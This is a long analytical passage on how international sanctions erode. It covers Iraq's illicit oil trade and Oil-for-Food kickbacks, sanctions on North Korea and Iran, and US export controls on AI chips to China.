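Jordan had bought Iraqi oil under yearly agreements since 1983 and depended on it. It kept buying after 1990, and in May 1991 the sanctions committee "took note" of the purchases, neither approving nor condemning them. Jordan received heavily discounted oil in exchange for up to $300 million of Jordanian goods, according to *United Nations* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. American law would have penalised Jordan and Turkey for breaching the UN embargo, so successive administrations waived the penalties for both every year.

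Iraq's neighbours complained that the embargo was hurting their own economies. The Security Council let them go on trading because the sanctioning states relied on them to stop military and dual-use goods (civilian items that can also help to make weapons) at the border.

Iraq sold little oil outside the sanctions between 1991 and 1996. The Volcker Committee, a UN inquiry led by the former American central banker Paul Volcker, found that these sales totaled $2.6 billion, all of it to Jordan. Iraq had about 36 million barrels a year available for such sales, roughly 3 percent of its peak pre-war output. Jordan's trade breached resolution 661, but it was hardly a sign of erosion because it had never stopped.

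The sanctions on Iraq eroded in 2000. Turkish firms had already been buying Iraqi oil privately, and early that year Turkey and Iraq formalized the trade in an agreement. Syria signed its own agreement with Iraq in the middle of the year and reopened a disused pipeline between the two countries. It could then use Iraqi oil at home and export its own at the world price. Iraq charged Syria about $6 a barrel less than the UN-approved price, so at the peak flow of 200,000 barrels a day the discount was worth up to $1.2 million a day. Egypt joined the trade on a small scale in 2001.

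According to the Volcker Committee, Iraq's oil sales outside UN control rose from $657 million in 1999 to nearly $2.5 billion in 2002, when Syria accounted for more than half. The committee's figures imply that about 9 percent of the oil leaving Iraq bypassed the UN in 1998, and about 25 percent in 2002. Smugglers also moved oil through the Persian Gulf, where an American-led naval force caught only about a quarter of it.

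These governments negotiated the deals themselves, so the usual term, "smuggling", is misleading. Unlike the African governments that had done so over Libya, they did not announce that they were leaving the coalition, and the Council did not make them choose between the coalition and the trade. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* says that the United States and other Council members knew of billions of dollars in such sales and did not punish the buyers.

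### Surcharges, kickbacks and favours

The embargo's effect on ordinary Iraqis did more than anything else to turn opinion against it. In central and southern Iraq, the proportion of young children with stunted growth rose from about 18 percent in 1991 to more than 30 percent in 1996. Lopez and Cortright, who defend the sanctions, accept that the sanctions and the wartime bombing contributed to hundreds of thousands of preventable child deaths during the 1990s. Experts working for the Volcker Committee estimated that up to 68,000 additional children under five died from 1991 to 1995, and thought the data for later years too poor to use.

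The Council responded with the Oil-for-Food Programme, which it authorised in April 1995 and which began in December 1996. Iraq could sell a limited amount of oil until December 1999, when the Council removed the limit. Buyers paid into a UN-controlled account, and the UN spent most of the money on food, medicine and other civilian goods. The programme worked as relief, and average food supplies recovered. By 1999 stunting had fallen to about 22 percent.

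But Iraq chose who bought the oil and who supplied the goods. In 1991 the Council had wanted UN agents inside the oil ministry to check contracts, and Iraq had refused. By 1996, with Iraqis going hungry, the UN gave way and let Iraq negotiate contracts without supervision. This allowed Iraq to extract money in two ways.

Iraq proposed a price for its oil somewhat below the market price, and the sanctions committee approved it. The buyer paid that price into the UN account, then paid Iraq a surcharge of 10 to 50 cents a barrel through a bank in Jordan or Lebanon or in cash at an Iraqi embassy. The embassy in Moscow alone took in more than $52 million. The scheme began in September 2000 and depended on buyers knowing their profit in advance. From October 2001 the United States and Britain used their places on the committee to delay setting the price until after delivery, and the surcharges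 faded out within a year.

On imports, Iraq told suppliers to raise their prices by about 10 percent and return the difference. The UN account paid the full invoice, so the UN unknowingly paid the bribe with money meant for Iraqi civilians. Many contracts called the bribe an "after-sales-service" fee. A Jordanian firm, for example, would lodge a performance bond worth 10 percent of the contract, and its bank would pass the bond to Iraq after the UN paid for the goods. According to Frontline, an Indian magazine, Volcker's final report found that 139 of 248 oil buyers paid surcharges and 2,253 of 3,614 suppliers paid kickbacks.

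Most of these firms' governments belonged to the coalition and had a duty to stop their companies from paying Iraq outside the UN account. The surcharges were widely known in the oil market.

Iraq also used oil contracts to reward its friends. It gave favoured people, parties and firms vouchers for set quantities of oil, and they could resell the vouchers to traders for 10 to 35 cents a barrel. Saddam Hussein, Iraq's ruler, personally approved the recipients. Recipients in Russia got 30 percent of the oil by volume, those in France 15 percent and those in China 10 percent. These countries were the three permanent members of the Security Council most critical of the embargo.

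These percentages do not show that Iraq bought anyone's vote. They include ordinary oil companies with refineries, and the Iraq Survey Group had no direct evidence that the individuals and parties on the lists ever received the proceeds. Iraqi officials also recalled that French firms were the most reluctant to pay the surcharge. Russia and France had other reasons to want the embargo lifted, including old debts and future oil contracts, and would probably have opposed it even without vouchers. Still, trying to influence them was cheap. The Volcker Committee estimated that the low prices behind the voucher scheme cost about $130 million, or 0.2 percent of the programme's oil revenue.

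### Three estimates of the money

Three investigations added up what Iraq earned illicitly. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Source of income | GAO | Iraq Survey Group | Volcker Committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surcharges on oil | 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Kickbacks on imports | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Trade outside the programme, from 1997 | 5.7 | 6.8 | 8.4 |
| Total from 1997 | 10.1 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
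| Total for the whole sanctions period | No estimate | 10.9 | 12.8 |

Part of the difference comes from the years covered. GAO counted only 1997 to 2002, while the other two covered the start of the sanctions into 2003.

The near match between GAO's and Volcker's estimates for the later years is a coincidence, because two opposite differences nearly cancel out. GAO, which worked without Iraqi records, assumed that Iraq had collected kickbacks and a surcharge of 25 cents on every barrel since 1997. Iraq made kickbacks general policy only in August 2000, and its ledgers show that surcharges started late that year. These assumptions put GAO's estimate about $2.6 billion above Volcker's. Its figure for smuggled oil was $2.7 billion below his, largely because GAO reduced the price by a third for most buyers and two-thirds for Jordan, while Volcker took the values from Iraqi sales records.

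Most of the difference between Volcker's estimate and the Iraq Survey Group's comes from trade with Jordan. The survey group estimated that Iraq earned $4.4 billion from this trade, while Volcker estimated $6 billion. Both estimated about $2 billion for 1991 to 1995. For 1996 to 1998, the survey group fell back on the trade levels that the Iraqi and Jordanian governments had announced, and arrived at $730 million. Volcker later obtained Iraqi sales data that put the total for those years at nearly $1.6 billion.

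Volcker's total is therefore probably the best estimate, though it overstates what Iraq could spend freely. Of the nearly $11 billion from trade outside the programme, only $4.5 billion arrived as cash. Most of the rest came as goods, often through accounts that Iraq could use only to buy from or through the country that took the oil. In March 2003, $444 million remained unspent in Jordan.

### The planes of August to October 2000

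Visitors to Baghdad in the 1990s usually flew to Amman, Jordan, and drove across the desert. Iraq reopened Baghdad's airport on 17 August 2000, and a Russian Yak-42 carrying oil executives landed that month. By 29 October, when a Palestinian Airlines plane arrived, 36 flights had landed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flights to Iraq Carry a Message to U.N* (2000).

| Date in 2000 | Flight | Standing with the sanctions committee |
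|---|---|---|
| August | Russian plane with oil executives | No authorisation |
| 17 September | Russian plane with five tons of medicine and 11 oil executives | Reports conflict |
| 22 September | French plane with about 75 medical staff, sports figures and activists | Notice only, hours before take-off |
| 23 September | Russian plane with medicine, oil officials, members of parliament, musicians and a football team | Approved |
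| October | Syrian plane with an agricultural delegation | Neither notice nor request |

The Russian flight of 17 September shows how unclear the approval procedure had become. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, noted that the BBC had reported the committee's approval, while the news agency AFP quoted a diplomat who said Russia had not waited for approval. According to Al Bawaba, a Middle Eastern news site, Russia had permission for a humanitarian flight but had not mentioned the oil executives.

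France went further five days later, with a flight organised by a private French group opposed to the sanctions. The French mission told the committee about the flight the evening before and said it was not asking for approval. Britain and the United States requested a delay to find out who was on board, but the plane left anyway. One official protest, reproduced by the journal Disarmament Diplomacy, called this a "blatant violation" and asked why France could not have waited twelve hours.

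France denied breaking any rule. Its ambassador wrote to the Council that the regulations required only notification, according to NNBW's *French plane arrives in Baghdad, defying U.N. request for delay*. Russia argued that no resolution banned regular passenger flights, and that charter flights carrying humanitarian supplies needed only notice. But the British inquiry into the Iraq war records in *Development of UK strategy and options, September 2000 to September 2001* that throughout the 1990s the committee and UN members had read resolution 670 as requiring approval for every civilian flight.

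The wording allowed both readings. Resolution 670, of September 1990, told states to stop aircraft from taking off with cargo for Iraq, apart from medical supplies and authorised food. It did not expressly forbid a plane carrying only passengers. But it also told states along the route to refuse passage unless the plane landed for inspection or the committee had approved the flight, and planes from Paris or Moscow have to cross other countries to reach Iraq. The French and Russian reading is therefore strained, though not absurd. Iran refused to let the Russian flight of 23 September 2000 cross its airspace, for reasons that were unclear at the time.

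The sanctions committee could not settle whether the sanctions on Iraq covered these flights, because France and Russia both sat on it and could block any ruling against them. Both could therefore resume flights while claiming to respect the sanctions. That claim was harder for the presidents who flew to Tripoli in 1998 to make, because the Libyan resolution plainly covered any aircraft. Smaller governments could then follow two permanent members of the Security Council at little risk, and Syria did so without giving notice.

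Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister, called the flights the beginning of the collapse of sanctions. He had an interest in saying so, and the count of 36 flights makes his case look stronger than it was. In October the sanctions committee's spokesman told Reilly, a reporter for United Press International, that all the planes had waited for authorisation except the French flight, the Russian one in August and the Syrian one. If the spokesman was right, most of the flights were lawful. But the committee was approving planeloads of oil executives and footballers as humanitarian missions. Britain and the United States could have blocked those flights but probably preferred a generous exemption to an open breach.

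The planes carried few passengers and almost no trade. The oil deals and kickbacks of the same months mattered far more to Iraq's finances. But the flights were more visible than a pipeline, and by October a Russian airline was planning a twice-weekly service. MEES's *Russian Airline Plans Regular Flights To Baghdad As Sanctions Erode* (2000) described the planned service as potentially the biggest challenge yet to the air embargo.

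### Narrowing the sanctions to keep the members

By early 2001, American officials were saying that support for enforcing the sanctions was collapsing. Colin Powell, the new secretary of state, proposed giving up most of the embargo to save the part that concerned weapons. The press called his plan "smart sanctions".

Before Resolution 1409 of May 2002, states could sell Iraq only what the Council or its committee allowed. The resolution let them sell any civilian goods except those on a "goods review list" of items with possible military uses. UN weapons inspectors checked each contract against the list and sent only the listed items to the committee, so a single suspect pump no longer delayed the rest of a water-treatment plant.

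The coalition had lost goodwill because of the old system. Any committee member could put a contract on hold, and about 60 American officials checked proposed sales for military uses. Volcker's experts found that holds had delayed repairs and made medical supplies and equipment less effective. During the negotiations Powell agreed to release American holds, which freed contracts for Russian, Chinese and French firms. The United States and Iraq were thus both seeking support from Russia, China and France, partly through the same Iraqi contracts.

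Narrowing the sanctions restored support for them on the Council, where Lopez and Cortright say a new consensus replaced the divisions of the late 1990s. They believe the narrower system could have lasted indefinitely, but nobody can know, because the invasion came only ten months after the change. The United States was also threatening war during those months, which gave governments that wanted to prevent one a special reason to show that containment still worked.

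Narrowing the sanctions also did nothing to reduce Iraq's illicit income. It did not close the Syrian pipeline, audit oil buyers or put monitors on the main border crossings, all of which Lopez and Cortright recommended. Iraq's sales outside the programme were higher in 2002 than in any earlier year. Kickbacks also continued. The Volcker Committee found that in the programme's last phase Iraq paid $293 a ton for one staple commodity, when the market price plus freight was $133.

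The change also had a less obvious effect, which was to reduce the pressure on Iraq to comply. Sanctions on weapons goods alone can deny a target those goods, but the monthly cost of holding out, $k$ in the earlier condition, falls to almost nothing for the civilian economy. Iraq had accepted permanent weapons monitoring in November 1993, when it could legally sell almost no oil. In 2002 it let inspectors back in only under threat of invasion.

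### Did the leaking embargo still deny Iraq weapons?

Lopez and Cortright think that people who call the Iraq sanctions a failure are measuring leakage instead of military effects. Oil, televisions and cash leaked, but Iraq's military decayed and its banned weapons programmes did not recover. American estimates they cite put Iraq's military spending above $15 billion in 1989 but below $1.4 billion a year during the following decade. Sanctions denied the government up to $250 billion in oil revenue, compared with roughly $10 billion in illicit income. In *'Oil for Food' Worked* (2004), James Dobbins similarly credited the programme with preventing Saddam from rebuilding his military threat.

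They also describe specific goods that never reached Iraq. In August 1995 a CIA team intercepted 115 missile gyroscopes in Jordan after an Israeli tip. Other governments blocked deliveries of a magnet production line, a filament-winding machine and the aluminium tubes that American officials later cited as evidence of a nuclear programme. A naval force searched more than 12,000 ships in ten years. The coalition could tolerate losing control of much of Iraq's general trade if it kept control of a few items that Iraq could not make and few suppliers sold.

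The Iraq Survey Group found that the budget of Iraq's Military Industrialization Commission, which ran much of the illicit buying, grew from $7.8 million in 1996 to $500 million in 2003. That contradicts the claim that "almost no money was available" for weapons development, unless the whole budget went to conventional arms. From 1998, firms in seven more countries (Russia, Poland, India, Belarus, Taiwan, Egypt and North Korea) became important suppliers of military or dual-use goods, and Yemen became a transit route. The Iraq Survey Group attributed the growth to weak export controls, poor government supervision, a lack of international condemnation and the potential profits.

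The Council had tolerated the neighbours' oil trade with Iraq partly so that they would keep weapons goods out, but this bargain had also failed. Syria took the oil and, according to the survey group, was more willing than any other neighbour to let military goods through. The general trade that evaded sanctions paid for the weapons goods and often used the same routes.

Yet the survey group also wrote that Saddam used the money to "slow the erosion" of his conventional forces, which falls short of rebuilding them. Even $500 million was about 3 percent of what Iraq had spent on its military in 1989. Inspectors who returned in November 2002 found no revived nuclear, chemical or biological programme.

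Sanctions were only one possible cause. UN inspectors had destroyed most of the banned weapons and factories by 1998, and Iraq may have held back from rebuilding because it hoped to get the sanctions lifted. Lopez and Cortright count both as successes for sanctions, since Iraq admitted the inspectors under economic pressure. That is fair for the 1990s, but it means that inspectors carried out much of the disarmament credited to the embargo. A month after the interception in Jordan, inspectors recovered a second load of gyroscopes from the Tigris, where Iraqi officials had dumped it. That load had got past the embargo, and only the searches inside Iraq prevented its use in missiles.

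Iraq had no weapons inspectors between December 1998 and November 2002, and its purchases grew fastest in those years. The effect was clearest in missiles, where the returning inspectors noted a surge of activity. They found that the Al Samoud 2 could fly 180 kilometres, above the permitted limit of 150. Iraq agreed to destroy the missiles and was still doing so when the invasion began.

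## North Korea and Iran: when permanent members of the Security Council withdraw support

A permanent member of the Security Council can do much more damage to sanctions than the African presidents who flew to Tripoli in 1998. They broke the flight ban but could not change it or stop the Council from objecting. A permanent member can use its veto to end a panel of experts, block further sanctions on the target and protect itself from any penalty for trading with it. It can also keep blocking the work of sanctions committees because it has a permanent seat on all of them, whereas an elected member leaves after two years.

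A permanent member cannot use its veto to end the UN sanctions on North Korea. They have no expiry date, so ending them takes a new resolution, which the other permanent members can veto. The veto also does not apply to procedural votes, such as those on the Council's agenda. A permanent member that turns against open-ended sanctions can therefore block only the parts that need renewal or unanimous agreement, as Russia did with the North Korean sanctions in 2024. Russia and China went further over Iran, denying that the sanctions were in force.

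### Ten resolutions on North Korea

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. By the end of 2017 it had fired more than 120 ballistic missiles, and the Council had adopted ten sanctions resolutions, according to a monitoring report published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. All ten passed unanimously, so Russia and China voted for every measure described below.

| Resolution | Main additions |
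|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | Ban on trade in heavy weapons and missile technology and on sales of luxury goods; a sanctions committee |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Ban on all North Korean arms exports; a panel of experts |
| 2087 and 2094 (early 2013) | More names on the list; limits on banking and bulk cash |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Inspection of all cargo; ban on exports of gold and rare earths |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Annual limit on coal exports |
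| 2356 (June 2017) | More names on the list |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| 2375 (September 2017) | Ban on textile exports and new work permits; first limit on refined oil |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Refined oil limited to 500,000 barrels a year; all workers abroad to go home by December 2019 |

The early resolutions on North Korea dealt mainly with weapons, while those of 2016 and 2017 were meant to cut off most of the country's export income. Their success depended heavily on China and Russia, which both border North Korea. China also accounts for most of its recorded trade. In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the two countries vetoed further sanctions that the United States proposed in response to new missile launches.

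### The veto of March 2024

According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*, the panel of experts had eight members, appointed by the Secretary-General. It reported twice a year, and the Council had renewed its mandate every year. In March 2024 the United States proposed another renewal, to 30 April 2025. The Council postponed the vote from 22 March to allow more negotiation, but the talks produced no new text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). On 28 March thirteen members voted for the renewal, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, so the mandate ran out a month later.

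Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, argued that the panel had "no added value" and was merely playing along with the West, China Daily (2024) reported. Russia had also wanted the Council to review the sanctions themselves every year. This was a fair request, and governments had similarly complained that the sanctions on Libya were open-ended. But annual reviews would require more evidence about how the sanctions were working, so the request was a poor reason to disband the panel.

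Western governments accused Russia of trying to avoid scrutiny while it bought North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine, according to PBS's *Russian veto effectively ends the UN panel that monitors North Korea* (2024). The timing supports their accusation, because Russia had voted to renew the panel as recently as March 2023, and by early 2024 the panel was looking into reports of the arms trade.

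The evasion began before the veto, while the panel was still at work. Many workers were still abroad when the deadline for sending them home passed in 2019, and arms shipments to Russia began in 2023. In this case, monitoring ended because Russia had changed sides. Its loss probably made further breaches easier, but nobody can separate that effect from Russia's growing need for shells and labour.

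### A replacement outside the UN

In October 2024 eleven governments formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to take over the panel's work. The members are the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary collective. No resolution authorises it, and no other state is obliged to answer its questions.

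North Korea has called the team's work "illegal" and irrelevant to the UN, according to Daily Maverick's *North Korea condemns multilateral sanction monitoring activity, KCNA says*. The work is not illegal, since governments are free to publish what they know about breaches of UN sanctions. North Korea is partly right about its relevance, because the team is not part of the UN, although it monitors UN resolutions.

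The MSMT therefore lacks several advantages that the panel had. The Council had urged all states to supply the panel with information, and the panel could recommend names for the UN's sanctions list. Its members included Russian and Chinese nationals, and its reports became UN documents. A government that wants to stay out of a quarrel between Washington and Moscow can more easily dismiss the MSMT's findings as one side's claims. Some Council members seem to feel that the team lacks the authority of a body with a Council mandate, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The forecast suggests that the team could admit more members and disclose more about how it works.

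The MSMT published only three reports in its first two years, each on a single subject: military cooperation with Russia (May 2025), cyber theft and IT workers (October 2025), and labour abroad (September 2026). It relies on published material and on information from its members, much of which outsiders cannot check. It did give 35 countries advance notice of the labour report and printed replies that contained new, substantive information.

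The team is stronger than the panel in one respect, because no rival power can veto its mandate, hold back its reports or bargain over their wording. In the *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT)*, issued with the labour report and published by the British foreign ministry (FCDO), its members still urged the Council to re-establish the panel with the same strength and structure as before.

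### Arms, oil, labour and stolen cryptocurrency

The team's first report concluded that North Korea had sent Russia more than 11,000 troops, 9 million shells and rockets and at least 100 ballistic missiles, according to Euromaidan Press' *North Korea's troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*. The governments behind these figures support Ukraine, but Russia and North Korea confirmed in April 2025 that the troops had fought. By buying the weapons, Russia breached the ban on North Korean arms exports that it had voted for in 2009.

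Russia sent fuel and weapons in return. The Open Source Centre, a British research group, used satellite images to estimate that North Korean tankers collected more than a million barrels of oil from a Russian port in about eight months of 2024. That is over twice the annual limit on refined oil. The estimate relies on assumptions about how full each tanker was, so it could be well off, but the true amount would have to be less than half the estimate for Russia to have stayed within the limit.

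*The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (MSMT, 2026) estimates that North Korean workers abroad earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The state takes 80 to 90 percent of their wages. Russia disguises some workers as students by giving them student visas, and others build military drones in Tatarstan. China sent home 10,000 to 20,000 workers between 2023 and 2025, then received about 10,000 new ones in the year to January 2026.

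The team estimated that 35,600 to 101,280 North Korean workers were in at least 17 countries. China had 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000, together more than 98 percent of the total at either end of the range. Nearly all other UN members have complied with this part of the sanctions or had no workers to send home, but North Korea still has a large labour force abroad.

North Korea earns more from theft than from labour. Its hackers stole $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025, according to the team's second report, as summarised in Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. A single attack on the exchange Bybit in February 2025 accounted for $1.4 billion. The American government later reported another $400 million stolen in the last three months of 2025, bringing the year's total to more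 than $2 billion, according to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026). Investigators can often trace stolen cryptocurrency because many ledgers are public, but proving who took it is harder.

Hackers can steal without a trading partner, so even perfect enforcement at the Chinese and Russian borders would not have stopped the Bybit attack. They still have to turn what they steal into cash or goods, and dealers and banks in other countries can refuse to help. The MSMT's members can at least act under their own laws against dealers that do help. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the members and the EU welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over cyber activity and overseas labour, and that North Korea replied that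 sanctions would not work.

### How snapback works

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), Iran limited its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators foresaw that if the Council simply lifted the sanctions and Iran then broke the deal, Russia or China could veto their return. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal, avoided this by making the Council vote on whether to continue the relief, so that a veto would restore the sanctions. This procedure, called snapback, had four steps.

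1. A participant in the deal notified the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. A period of 30 days began.
3. Any Council member could propose a resolution to continue the relief. If nobody did so within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
4. If the Council had not adopted such a resolution when the 30 days ended, the old sanctions returned without a further vote.

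A veto could only help restore the sanctions. Britain or France could notify the Council and then veto the resolution to continue the relief, and Russia and China had no procedural way to stop them. If nobody used this option, it would end when resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. By then Iran had a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and had kept inspectors away from the sites damaged in the Israeli and American strikes that June. On 19 September only four Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief. A week later a Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months also got four votes. Each draft needed nine votes to pass, so both failed without a veto.

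The sanctions on Iran returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. They include asset freezes, an arms embargo and a ban on trade in missile technology.

### Did the sanctions lawfully return?

Russia and China say the three European governments had no right to start the procedure, because a government that breaks an agreement cannot use the remedies in it. The ICJ accepted a similar principle in its 1971 opinion on Namibia. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while Iran was still keeping to the nuclear limits. The Europeans then failed to deliver much of the trade Iran had expected, and in October 2023 they kept sanctions that the deal required them to lift.

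China's deputy ambassador, Sun Lei, also complained of "legal and procedural loopholes" and said that the Council had never agreed that the Europeans could use snapback, according to Iran International's *Russia, China reject Iran sanctions at Security Council showdown*. Part of the procedural complaint is that the Europeans went to the Council before exhausting the deal's dispute-settlement process.

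Russia and China can also point to August 2020, when the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the deal. Nearly every other Council member, including Britain and France, replied that the United States was no longer a participant and treated its notice as having no effect. If states could judge for themselves whether the United States was entitled to give notice, Russia and China can argue that they may judge whether the Europeans were.

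The European reply rests mainly on the text of Resolution 2231, which requires only that a participant notify the Council of what it "believes" is significant non-performance. The Council does not have to agree, and the participant need not have kept all its own commitments. The three European states had remained in the deal, unlike the United States when it attempted snapback in 2020, and had started the deal's dispute process in January 2020 without resolving anything. The purpose of snapback also supports their case, because the procedure was written to remove the veto, and Russia would regain it if it could cancel snapback by declaring that the Europeans had behaved badly.

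Russia and China also argue that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) notes that the Council's consideration of Iran was to end on that date only if nobody had activated snapback, so the argument works only if the Europeans' notice was already invalid. Iran's ambassador still treated the date as decisive, telling the Council in December 2025 that the resolution had "ceased to have any legal effect", as reported in Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025).

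The Europeans have the better legal case, because resolution 2231 did not make snapback depend on who had broken the deal first. Russia and China have a stronger point about fairness, since Iran lost most of the deal's benefits before it began to exceed the limits.

In 1998, OAU leaders accepted that the Council had adopted the sanctions on Libya and that they were still in force, but argued that they violated the UN Charter. That put the OAU in conflict with the Council's authority. Russia and China, by contrast, claim to be defending that authority. They say that they are following resolution 2231 as written and that the Europeans are ignoring it, so they can arm Iran without admitting that they are disobeying the Council.

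Russia and China's argument is also narrower than the OAU's, because a dispute about who may give notice under one resolution affects few other sanctions. The OAU's members would have kept complying in return for a trial in a neutral country, but Russia and China have no equivalent condition because they do not think there is anything to comply with.

However, dozens of governments backed the OAU's call for a neutral trial, while only China and Russia have voted against the Council's meetings on the restored Iran sanctions. The ICJ was also already hearing a case that Libya had brought. The General Assembly, where no state has a veto, could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on snapback, but such opinions do not bind states, so the losing side could ignore it.

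### A committee that does not meet

Snapback restored the Council's Iran committee and authorised a panel of experts to support it. The committee had still not met a year later, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. Resolution 2231 had protected the sanctions from a veto but had left the committee working by consensus, so China and Russia could stop it by withholding agreement.

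They did so repeatedly in 2026. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) recounts that in March they objected to an American draft report on the committee's work and held up the Council's programme for the month. In April they opposed updates to the sanctions list and rejected UN officials' nominees for the panel. They could not stop the Council from discussing the committee, because the agenda is a procedural matter. In March, June and July the Council adopted the agenda by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining.

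On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend the panel's mandate for a year, though the panel had no members. The vote was again 11 to 2 with the same two abstentions, but this time Russia and China were able to veto the draft, and did. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions remained "binding on each and every UN member state", according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). The mandate lapsed ten days later.

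The dispute over the Iran committee also affected sanctions unrelated to Iran. Council members normally agree on the chairs of all their committees together, and the dispute prevented any agreement for 2026. By August the deadlock had lasted a record eight months, and each month's Council president was filling in for the missing chairs, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). The North Korea committee was among those without a chair.

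The United States now wants a monitoring body outside the Council. Its ambassador, Mike Waltz, said on 1 October that it would form a panel and invite other countries to join, though JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* noted that he did not explain how it would work. The obvious model is the MSMT, which monitors sanctions on North Korea. Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions*, an Associated Press report, suggested that France, Germany, Britain and the United States might take part. The new body would have more trouble appearing impartial than the MSMT does, because the United States has been at war with Iran since February 2026.

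Without a panel, most public allegations of breaches come from the American government. Waltz said that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, and another American envoy said that attack helicopters followed in January 2026, according to the government-funded broadcaster VOA. Both claims are plausible, because Russia bought Iranian drones for its war in Ukraine and says that no embargo exists. But the United States has an interest in making them, and no neutral investigator has checked them.

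It is also unclear how many states apply the restored sanctions. The EU reinstated its measures within two days of snapback, and Japan and Turkey also froze Iranian assets. Turkey's decision matters more than most because it borders Iran. There is little information about other countries because the committee that would normally collect their reports is not functioning. Eleven Council members consistently vote as though the sanctions are valid, but their votes do not show whether their customs officers enforce them.

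### Iranian oil and the American blockade

China's purchases of Iranian oil were mostly outside this legal dispute because the UN sanctions that returned in 2025 do not ban them. The United States had tried to close this coverage gap with secondary sanctions on refiners, traders and tankers, with little success. Iran earned about $48 billion in 2025 from sales of crude and condensate, a very light oil. Iranian oil made up as much as 13 percent of China's seaborne crude imports before the war, according to Business Standard's *China refiners turn to Iraqi oil as US blockade cuts off Iran*.

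The trade collapsed in 2026 because the US Navy stopped the tankers. The United States blockaded Iranian ports in mid-April, then lifted the blockade early in the summer and briefly waived its oil sanctions under an interim agreement. It restored the blockade on 13 July after the agreement broke down. Liu and Chen (2026) reported in *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* that by late August Chinese buyers were receiving fewer offers at higher prices. According to MarineLink's *Visible Crude Loadings Halt, Iran's Empty Tankers Remain Idle Since September*, no Iranian tanker with its tracking signal on appeared to load crude in the Gulf between 17 September and early November, and satellite images showed no other tankers loading at the main export terminal.

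Some other products still got through the blockade. *Iranian Oil Is Trickling Through the U.S. Blockade of Hormuz*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times, describes more than 180 cargoes of bottled gas, bitumen, petrochemicals and refined products worth about $1 billion. That was about 4 percent of what crude would have earned at the 2025 rate over the roughly six and a half months in total that the blockade had by then been in force. More than a third of the cargoes went to the United Arab Emirates, even though Iran had attacked Gulf states during the war.

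China, Iran's biggest customer, did not join the coalition. Its private refiners used to buy Iranian crude at a discount, but by November they were buying Iraqi crude at $11 to $13 a barrel above the benchmark price. The share of Iran's trade cut off, defined earlier as $S$, rose sharply without a change in China's policy. Force cut off trade that sanctions had not, but this took a war, and the effect lasts only while the navy stays.

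Iran's rulers can make the same calculation. In *The US Blockade of Iran Holds*, the economist Brooks (2026) inferred from China's crude imports that the blockade was working. Those imports had fallen by about two million barrels a day, as much as Iran used to export. The match may be partly a coincidence, since the fighting also disrupted other Gulf exporters, but the tanker data support his inference. Even so, he thought the blockade's effect had already peaked. He argued that after the president's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, Iran could expect that it would have to hold out only until January.

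## AI chips since 2022: smuggling and changing export controls

China helped Iran withstand American sanctions by buying its oil, but in the most recent case China is the target. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, which companies link by the thousand to train and run AI systems. A few allies have restricted sales of the machines that make such chips.

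These controls are the closest existing case to an embargo on an AI haven. They restrict the hardware that advanced AI needs, and they depend on other governments because factories in Taiwan make many of the chips, using some Dutch and Japanese equipment. No UN resolution supports the controls, and China could veto one.

China is probably a much harder target than an AI haven would be, because it has its own chip industry, it can retaliate, and American presidents want other things from it. The chip controls also contain no condition that China could meet to end them, whereas Libya could get its sanctions suspended by handing over two men. The controls are meant to deny China chips, so the share of trade they cut and the cost of replacing it matter more here than how long China expects to hold out.

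### The coalition and its changing rules

The American rules have changed direction twice in four years.

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on sales of advanced chips to China | Tighter |
| October 2023 | Extension to chips designed to fall just below the first limits, to Middle Eastern countries and to Chinese-headquartered firms abroad | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing scheme, due to take effect in May | Tighter on paper |
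| April 2025 | Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the worldwide scheme | Looser |
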